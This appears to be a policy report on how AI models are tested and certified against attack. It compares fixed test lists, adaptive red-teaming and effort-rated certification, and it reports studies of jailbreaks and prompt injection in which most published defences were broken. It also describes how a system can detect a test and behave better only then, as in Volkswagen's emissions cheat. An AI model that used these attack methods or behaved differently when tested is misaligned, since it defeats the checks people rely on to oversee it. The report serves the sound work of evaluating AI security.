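The evaluator was not neutral either. In the announcement, the US commerce secretary welcomed the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain, and later work from outside government found something similar. *Security Stress Test*, a 2026 study by the research group FAR.AI, put harmful requests to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request. When the testers used three attack strategies, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

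V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a list of direct questions. The Chinese refusal test doesn't require anything harder, so meeting a pass mark of 95%, or even 100%, is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a reworded question.

### How Volkswagen recognised the test

In the Volkswagen case the attacker was the tested firm, which knew exactly what the test would be.

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it submits results from laboratory tests in which the car runs on rollers, following a published speed profile. The main profile imitates 11 miles of stop-and-go town driving and lasts 1,877 seconds. The car passes if its exhaust stays within the limits for nitrogen oxides and other pollutants.

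According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen supervisors realised in 2006 that the company could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limit and attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them then wrote software that could detect when the car was being tested.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engine software detected official tests. When the car started under ordinary conditions, the software treated the drive as a test and kept the exhaust controls fully on. It then tracked the distance travelled over time. Every official test has its own curve of distance against time, and the software stored an upper and a lower bound around each curve. Once the car had gone outside the bounds for every test, the software reduced the controls. Emissions of nitrogen oxides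 then rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

The method worked because its errors were mostly harmless to Volkswagen. If an ordinary journey resembled a test, the car ran clean for longer than necessary. But in 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were spending too long in test mode. They made the detection more precise by adding a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second helped to rule out a test. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

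In the early 1990s, Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

A fairly simple experiment exposed Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The researchers could detect this without knowing anything about the software, just by measuring the exhaust under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

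Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for the next 17 months. They admitted the truth only after regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. By then the company had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of earlier multi-billion-dollar settlements.

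A retailer could do the same thing with its chatbot, with much less engineering. If all the testing firm's messages come from one network in the same week, the retailer can give those accounts a more cautious version of the chatbot, and the firm would certify a version that no customer uses.

### How Europe moved the test onto the road

Fraud was only part of the problem. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90% exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many of the carmakers didn't hide what their software was doing. They argued that it fell under a legal exemption that allows a car to reduce its exhaust controls when necessary to protect the engine.

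ICCT (2016) found that American and European law defined the exemptions in effectively the same terms but handled them differently. In the United States, a maker applying for a certificate has to list and justify every device that alters the emission controls. Volkswagen left its device off the list, so the rule didn't catch the deception, but prosecutors could point to a clear false statement as a result.

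Within a week of publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. The European Union, where diesels were far more common, went further and changed the approval test. Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a test on public roads, with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. The test lasts 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. It has no preset speed profile, so the car's software cannot detect the test by matching the journey to a known one. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides during the road test. The EU later cut this to 1.43 times.

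The EU also extended testing to cars that people already own. Makers and national authorities must check these cars, and independent laboratories may also do so. Under rules that have applied since 2020, each country must run at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles it registers. The European Commission can also fine a maker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules, so the total fine grows with the number of cars, just as the retailer's fine grows with the number of weak channels.

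Road tests count only within certain ranges of temperature and altitude, and a car can measure both. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Volkswagen software that kept the exhaust controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C. The company had installed the software in an update that was supposed to remove the original defeat device.

Investigators can also look for defeat devices directly. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method based on testing the vehicle, so outsiders can use it without access to the code. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches the code. It analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's engine software, taking less than two minutes on average for each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. The program looks for stored test curves, so it would miss a device like the one they found in a Fiat, which used a timer. Emission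 tests are short, so a car with a timer can pass by running clean for about as long as a test lasts.

### Face verification and the video that skips the camera

Many banks let new customers prove their identity by taking a picture of their face with a phone. Software compares the picture with their passport photo. A fraudster with a stolen passport might hold up a printed photo of its owner, play a video on another screen, or wear a mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test whether the software detects these attacks.

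A laboratory collects several types of fake, presents each one to the camera many times, and records how often it gets through. It also records how often the software wrongly rejects a genuine customer, since software that rejected everybody would stop every fake. This standard deals with attackers better than the Chinese one in one important respect, because it calls for a separate error rate for each type of fake. The result for fakes that take a given level of effort is the rate of the most successful type. If photographs and masks take the same level of effort, a system that stops every photograph but lets through half the masks therefore gets an error rate of at least 50%, even if its average is lower.

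The standard sets no pass mark, so certification schemes and buyers choose their own. Two products tested to the same standard may therefore have faced different fakes and different thresholds. If a laboratory presents one kind of mask 150 times and it never succeeds, the laboratory still can't rule out a success rate of about 2%, by the $3/n$ rule.

The largest gap is that the standard covers only what happens in front of the camera. As detection of masks and photographs improved, fraudsters began to use injection attacks, which feed a recording or a synthetic face directly into the data stream in place of the camera's picture. The false video has no paper edges or screen glare, the kinds of signs the software has learned to look for. A certificate under ISO/IEC 30107-3 is still accurate, but it does not show whether the software can resist injection. It is hard to know how common these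 attacks have become, because many published counts come from companies that sell protection against them.

The European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing defences against false video fed into a system, in 2024, seven years after the first edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3. Testers consider both how the false video gets in and what kind of video it is, since a product may resist one combination and accept another. ISO/IEC 25456 is the international successor. A supplier that has passed only the older ISO/IEC 30107-3 tests can truthfully advertise a certified defence against fake faces, so a bank needs to ask which standard the certificate refers to.

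### What fixed lists do well

A regulator that gave up fixed lists would lose tests that are cheap and repeatable. A laboratory can prepare each test once and run it on every product, and a maker that disputes a failure can ask another laboratory to run the same test. Contag and colleagues, who have good reason to distrust the published driving cycles, accept that standard, public conditions let an independent party test transparently and fairly.

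Fixed lists also make products comparable. NIST could compare 94% with 8% because CAISI ran the same kinds of test on every model. If separate teams had each spent a week attacking one model in their own way, differences in the teams' skill would have affected the results. The evaluation used a common jailbreak, so its results don't show how the models would respond to new attacks. But a model that fails against a well-known attack 94% of the time has a serious problem, and a test that took little effort was enough to find it.

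A written test is also easier to enforce, because it is fairly easy to prove in court that a company lied about a specified test and difficult to prove that it failed to make its product "appropriately" robust. The Department of Justice could show that the law required a certificate, that the certificate depended on published tests, and that Volkswagen had built software to cheat on them. The signatures on a Chinese assessment may help in a similar way by identifying which managers vouched for the result. Regulators must still be willing to enforce the rules, and in a note at the start of the English translation of GB/T 45654, the editor doubts whether the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

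All these advantages concern failures that somebody has already thought of. A product that fails a fixed test has a known flaw, and keeping it off the market protects people from attackers who copy known methods, probably the majority of attackers. A pass gives much less information about how the product would fare against an attacker who has read the list.

### What the three repairs have in common

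Each repair added conditions that the earlier test had left out. China added languages and kinds of output, the EU added public roads and cars in everyday use, and the standards bodies added injected video. The EU and the standards bodies made their repairs only after somebody had exploited the gaps, and the repairs took years. Volkswagen's software was in American cars from the 2009 model year, eight years before European road tests became compulsory. There is less evidence that the Chinese changes responded to particular attacks, and those changes still leave jailbreaks to the discretion of whoever writes the questions.

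China and the standards bodies mostly made the list longer, which forces an attacker to look for another gap but still shows what will be tested. The European fix also made the test harder to predict. A road test has no fixed speed profile, and an independent laboratory can test a customer's car without the maker knowing in advance. Road testing is more expensive, and it is less repeatable because traffic and weather vary between trips. The EU also had to allow a wider margin above the limit, partly because portable instruments are less precise.

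For the retailer's assistant, the equivalent would be testers who use ordinary customer accounts, choose their own messages and come back after launch. The retailer would find it hard to recognise them, so it would have to make the assistant safe for everybody. But the testers would still need to be good at finding weaknesses, because an unpredictable test with easy questions would miss the same jailbreaks as a published one.

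## Testing by attackers who adapt to the defence

The best source of hard test questions is usually the system under test. In an adaptive evaluation, red-teamers study a particular defence and look for questions that defeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. If the maker changes the defence, the testers have to attack the new version.

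### The method, step by step

Suppose the retailer adds a detector that scans attached invoices and blocks any that seem to contain instructions to the assistant. A tester begins by listing the assumptions behind this defence, because each one suggests a way to attack it. The first is that text capable of diverting the assistant looks like an instruction. The second is that the detector can recognise such text without knowing what the customer asked for.

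The tester writes a batch of invoices based on one of these ideas, submits them and scores the results. An invoice might score 0 if the detector blocks it, 1 if it gets through but has no effect, 2 if it makes the assistant start discussing a refund, and 3 if it produces a forbidden refund. The tester keeps the highest-scoring invoices, writes variations on them and repeats until a refund goes through or the budget of time, money or attempts runs out.

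The partial scores make this better than random testing. Because of them, the attacker with the lost-parcel story needed about 30 tries instead of 1,000. But a program that searches for high scores may find a way to get them without achieving anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand.

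Testers who use several attacks should also count every target on which at least one attack works. If three attacks each work on a different 30 of 100 targets, the system has failed on 90, but a tester who reports only the best single attack would report 30. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends recording the best attack for each target rather than the best attack overall.

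### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

The attacks in the 2018 study got past seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who proposed defences responded by testing against adaptive attacks more often. Almost none had done so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the recent defences they chose, although almost every one had already been tested against adaptive attacks. The original testers had often reused an attack designed for a different defence. One defence made the network's output vary erratically in response to tiny changes to the input, which misleads an attacker who follows the slope towards a wrong answer. It does little to stop an attacker whose search method doesn't use the slope. The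 successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

A certifier who required only "adaptive testing" would therefore have approved most of these 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone must understand each defence and tune the attack to it. Later work on language models has weakened that conclusion, though people still found attacks that programs missed.

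### Twelve published defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with methods suited to it. They later published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

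The study used four kinds of attack. The first used the model's gradients and was tried on only one defence. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with five tries per session and 32 sessions for each target. The third had a language model write variations on the most promising attempts so far, with up to 800 queries. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

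| How the defence works | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds markings or instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI Detector | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
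| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the rates are the share of targets for which the attack eventually worked, however many tries it took. The Data Sentinel figure is how accurately the diverted model did the attacker's task. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents.

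The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small model, show most clearly what a fixed list of attacks can miss. AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against it, with or without any of seven added defences, so a certifier who used only those attacks would have given all eight versions a perfect mark. The automated search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios and the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

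The attackers had generous access, including to each detector's confidence, which most outsiders could not see. But secrecy doesn't seem to help much. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The search program still succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this design, and 95% of the time with one. PIGuard held up best among the detectors, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

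Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but this doesn't show that every possible defence fails. They left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because injected text can't change the plan and the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. These systems can't do every job. For example, an assistant that plans before opening an invoice can't use what the invoice says to decide what to do next. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences that do let the model act on what it reads, and bypassed each of them more than half the time.

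### One try compared with fifteen

An attacker who gets 800 tries will do better than one who gets a single try, even without learning anything. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the effect of learning from that of making more tries. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI system does an office task, such as reviewing expense claims, and an attacking model controls one piece of the text it reads. The attacker wins if the output breaks a stated rule. Three models each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.

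| Defending model | Attacker's wins, counting only the first round | Attacker's wins within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the full 15 rounds. The share of all contests won rose from 9.0% after ten rounds to 11.4% after 15, so more rounds would probably have produced more wins.

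The attacker remembered every earlier round, but the defender started afresh each time, like a retailer's assistant that can't see a fraudster's previous chats. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory and kept the limit of 15 attempts. Attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without one won none. Giving the defender a memory reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. A retailer could benefit similarly from linking a customer's chats, as long as the customer doesn't open a new account.

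The averages hide large differences between scenarios. In a repeat with more contests, Opus 4.6 leaked another user's password in 30 of 60 contests but never accepted forged review scores for a conference paper. Gemini leaked the password in 3 of 60 and accepted the forged scores in 26. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to distrust late additions that contradict the main text. This stopped every attack in two scenarios that depended on forged authority, where attackers had previously won 23 of 90 contests. It made no difference to the password leaks, so an attacker facing the repaired system would switch to asking for passwords.

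### Four families of attack on Claude models

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a much larger automated test, first released in June 2026 and later extended to a newer model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. Franco used a model with its safeguards removed to try to get Anthropic's models to fulfil the requests. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

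| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: tries several rewordings and develops the best | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Refinement: rewrites one request after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% (incomplete) | Not run |
| Persuasion: makes one reworded request, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises: codes, templates and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

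The rates in the last row count single messages, while a tree search sends many messages for each request, so the two aren't directly comparable. But even if each of the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 involved a different request, disguises would have worked on only about 1% of the 7,826 requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. A test that used only well-known disguises would find almost nothing wrong with either model.

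Adaptation matters less for Fable 5.1, because a single persuasive message succeeded against it almost as often as a full search. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Fable 5, the model it replaced, with persuasion alone succeeding eighteen times as often. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that increase but probably not all of it.

Attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, partly because Fable 5 answered 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An unanswered request does no harm, so Fable 5's advantage is real, but it may disappear if the maker later tunes the model to refuse less.

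Successful attacks usually worked within the first two steps, and Franco infers that further effort yields little. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues, whose attackers were still finding new successes at round 15. But Franco's tree search stopped after three steps, so it couldn't have found attacks that need more. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring a company would normally add, which would lower the attacks' success rates. The tests didn't include human attackers, who might raise those rates.

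### Conversation length, language, images and tool output

The retailer's testing firm tried only short English chats. There is good evidence that defences are weaker against attacks through long conversations and documents, mixed evidence for other languages, and little evidence for images.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models, mostly from 2024. Single harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time in nearly every case. Long conversations in English succeeded between 53% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. This comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because the long conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already worked on other models. *MultiBreak* (2026) makes a fairer comparison between single messages and conversations with the same harmful aims, and also finds that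 attacks succeed more often over more turns. One likely reason, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), is that many safeguards work best when a single message makes the harmful intention plain; over several turns, an attacker can avoid sending such a message.

Translation used to be an easy way around safeguards. In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers about 83% of the time to a set of harmful questions in Kiswahili. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated that test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap in harmful answers between widely and rarely used languages had largely closed. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was no more than one percentage point. A review published a few months later, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), still describes safeguards as significantly weaker in rarely used languages, but one of its most striking figures, a 79%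 success rate for attacks, comes from GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

The newer result is better evidence about current models, but the repeated test used a fixed list of questions, and an attacker who speaks Kiswahili can hold a conversation. When Marx and Dunaiski asked native speakers to adapt their messages to the models' replies, average success rose from 60% to 76%. They attribute this to better translation. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve, so the freedom to adapt probably explains some of the increase.

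The best evidence on attacks through tool output, meaning the documents, emails and web pages that an AI agent reads while working, comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept the agent's reply from revealing it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

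Attackers can break a model in many scenarios even if few of their attempts succeed. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried on it, or 35%. Under a rule that allowed an attack success rate of up to 1%, this model would pass if the regulator counted attempts but fail if the regulator counted scenarios.

The same contest included agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Attacks on these succeeded in 3.1% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents that use other tools and 2.5% for coding agents. Most models were most vulnerable when using other tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were most vulnerable when using screenshots, at 16.2% and 1.1% respectively. The attackers planted their material in places such as sidebars and advertisements, so these results are little evidence of how a model would handle a doctored photograph of a broken vase.

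### What it means when a red team finds nothing

A successful attack proves that the system can fail, and anyone can check the transcript. If a red team doesn't succeed, the result shows only that this team found nothing with the access and time it had. Nasr and colleagues point out that an evaluation can't prove a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken.

The $3/n$ rule does not give a valid failure rate for a red-teaming result, because the rule requires a random sample and red-teamers choose each attempt based on the previous ones. Another team may start with an idea that the first never tried.

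In the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers without a memory lost all 36 contests, which by the $3/n$ rule would exclude a success rate above about 8%. Attackers with a memory won 36% of contests in the same scenarios, against the same defenders and with the same number of attempts. The 8% limit was therefore valid only for attackers who can't learn.

A team may also stop too soon. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker had no success against Data Sentinel at first. Midway through training it found a few attempts that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. A tester whose budget ran out before that point would have reported no successful attacks. Grading may also miss successes. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, about confidential supplier assessments, the main check found no leaks in 45 contests, while a broader check flagged 24. Some of the flagged responses only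 repeated words that the attacker had supplied, but a reader who saw only the main check's result would not have known that any responses needed a closer look.

A clean result is still some evidence that a system has no serious weakness, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that the retailer's assistant has a serious weakness or has none. If the team would find such a weakness 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to about 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. A regulator could estimate a team's detection rate by giving it systems with known flaws and counting how many it finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

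### Skill, repetition and enforcement

Red-team results depend on who does the testing, so whether a maker passes could depend on its testers' skill. Marx and Dunaiski's three isiZulu speakers had success rates from 29% to 79%. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants collectively broke all 29 of the scenarios that the automated search also faced, while the search broke 69%. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

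A minimum budget removes some of this luck by ruling out a token effort. A regulator could, for example, require 200 hours of skilled work and 10,000 automated attempts. No figure is obviously enough, though, because Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model kept growing roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Using several teams helps because they find different attacks. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they had 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone, though the three also had three times as many contests. Independent teams also allow limited statistical conclusions, since a regulator can treat each team, rather than each attempt, as one test. If five teams drawn at random from all capable attackers find nothing, the regulator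 can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 45% of such attackers would succeed. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 teams.

Human testers cannot repeat a red-team test exactly, because they learn from the first attempt. Even the same transcripts can yield different results, depending on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. In Franco's study, the jailbreak rate for Opus 4.8, across tree search and persuasion together, was 10.4% if one judge out of five was enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published rates for long conversations, because the studies differ in their judges, turn limits and stopping rules. It recommends that testers state the maximum number of turns, what the attacker can see, whether the conversation resets between trials, and what counts as success. Publishing these details lets a second team attempt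 the same test, though the two teams may not be equally skilled.

Testers can also save successful attacks and run them again. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful message sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and 12% on other models. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the maker has fixed a problem. Several failures in a row are better evidence, but only about that attack. A collection of old attacks is fixed, so a maker can train its model on it, which is roughly how MetaSecAlign reached 2%.

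The contest organisers hold new rounds to try to keep their list up to date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with the UK's AI Security Institute, the American CAISI and several large developers as partners. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave the rest to the government institutes, and gave each developer its own share. This keeps working attacks away from fraudsters but makes the results harder for anyone else to check.

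Enforcement is the hardest of these problems. The tested firm can itself act as the attacker by hiring a weak team, giving it little access and truthfully reporting that the team found nothing. A regulator can discourage this by choosing the team itself and paying extra for each confirmed flaw. It can also check the logs for how many hours the team worked, what access it had and how many different ideas it tried. A court can establish these facts, but whether the team tried hard enough is a matter of opinion.

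Setting a pass mark is also difficult. A rule that no red team may break the system would have failed all 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, including the one that resisted 99.5% of attempts. It would also favour makers whose testers were unskilled. A good enough attacker will probably succeed, so a workable rule has to specify how much work breaking the system should take.

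## Certifying against a stated level of attacker effort

A certifier can state how much effort an attacker would need to break a product, instead of declaring it secure. Buyers can then compare that effort with what an attacker stands to gain. A retailer can probably accept an attack that takes an expert two months to steal €50, but not one that takes a beginner an afternoon.

### How Common Criteria evaluators score an attack

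The most established way to rate attacker effort comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The maker chooses one of five levels, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, based on how capable it expects attackers to be. An evaluator then follows the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

The evaluator first looks for weaknesses. At level 1, the evaluator only searches public sources for known flaws. From level 3, the search includes academic research, and at levels 4 and 5 the evaluator also works through the design documents according to a plan. The evaluator then tries to exploit the weaknesses, which may reveal new ones, so the two steps often repeat. Finally, the evaluator scores each successful attack on five factors and adds up the points.

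Suppose an evaluator attacks the retailer's assistant with an invoice whose hidden text triggers a forbidden refund. The retailer then adds a detector and starts suspending suspicious accounts, and the evaluator tries again. The methodology counts how many copies of a product an attacker needs. In this example, it would count customer accounts instead.

| Factor | Range of points | First attack | Attack after the repairs |
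|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Ten days: 2 | Six weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Public: 0 | Shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | A few hours, three accounts: 1 | Three weeks, 40 accounts: 4 |
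| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) | Ordinary computer: 0 | Purpose-written search program: 4 |
| Total | | 6 | 24 |

The easiest successful attack determines the result:

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attacker it requires | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
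| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 5 |

The first attack would make the assistant fail at every level. After the repairs, the assistant could pass level 4, even though the evaluator broke it.

The points are rough and, by the methodology's own account, "not mathematically proven", and they may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators often estimate part of a score without carrying out the whole attack. Weaknesses that are each rated hard to exploit can also combine into an easier attack, and according to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, the ratings don't really account for attacks with several parts.

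A more basic limitation is that a successful attack sets only an upper limit on the effort needed to break a product, while buyers want to know the lower limit. The second attack shows that 24 points of effort are enough, but 10 might also be enough if the evaluator missed an easier attack. Evaluators also have no duty to look beyond the level the maker chose, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). A level 2 certificate therefore gives no information about resistance to more capable attackers.

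### The EU scheme and a proposal for AI

The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, groups the five levels into two grades. Under Article 4 of the EUCC regulation, a "substantial" certificate covers level 1 or 2 and a "high" certificate covers level 3, 4 or 5. An attack worth 14 points would rule out levels 4 and 5 but is compatible with a "high" certificate at level 3, so buyers need to know the level as well as the grade. The European Commission expects makers to document the product's intended use and its risks so that the certifier can judge whether the level is suitable, which means makers can't simply choose the easiest one.

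*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, presented at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome on 1 October 2026, proposes using the method for AI systems. It describes a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements, for systems that use machine learning. Evaluators would apply ordinary penetration testing to the AI-specific assets defined in a draft EU cybersecurity standard, instead of concentrating on exploiting the model itself.

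Existing laboratories could presumably do much of this work already, but they might test everything around the model thoroughly and spend little time testing whether prompts could make it issue a refund it shouldn't.

### Banks with a legal duty to be attacked

A regulator can also specify how much effort the testers must make. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test.

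An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. A small control team inside the bank chooses at least three, and the authority must approve the report that contains them before the attack begins. At most one scenario may depart from known threats, so the test is realistic about existing criminals but leaves limited room for attacks that nobody has tried.

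The control team also chooses the attackers, although the authority can reject them. An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience with such tests and two other testers with at least two years each. A bank may use its own staff if the authority approves, but it must use an outside team for every third test.

The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The bank's security staff don't know about the test, so they can't prepare for it or be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can look for weaknesses behind the barrier that stopped them.

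The testers deliver their report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks, the security staff write their own report and replay the attack with the testers. The bank then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing each weakness, including its root cause and who is responsible for the repair.

Finally, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. There is no pass mark for resisting the attack, so a bank has less reason to hire a weak team. But customers can't learn from the attestation whether the testers broke in within two days or failed to break in over 12 weeks. Such a test would also be too expensive for most retailers, and the Commission restricts it to firms whose importance justifies the cost and risk.

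### FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaking four models

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. Its July 2026 leaderboard estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a subject area. The five areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public papers, code and forums. One technique presents the harmful request as a gap in a technical book, and others add a persona or encode the text. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

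The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. A response counted as a jailbreak only if three automated graders all rated it relevant, compliant and detailed enough. In a check against human judgements, the graders missed about 24% of real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2% of other responses, so the counts are probably too low.

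| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

For cyber threats alone, Grok's figure was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These prices cover the fees for using the models. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so someone starting from nothing would pay more.

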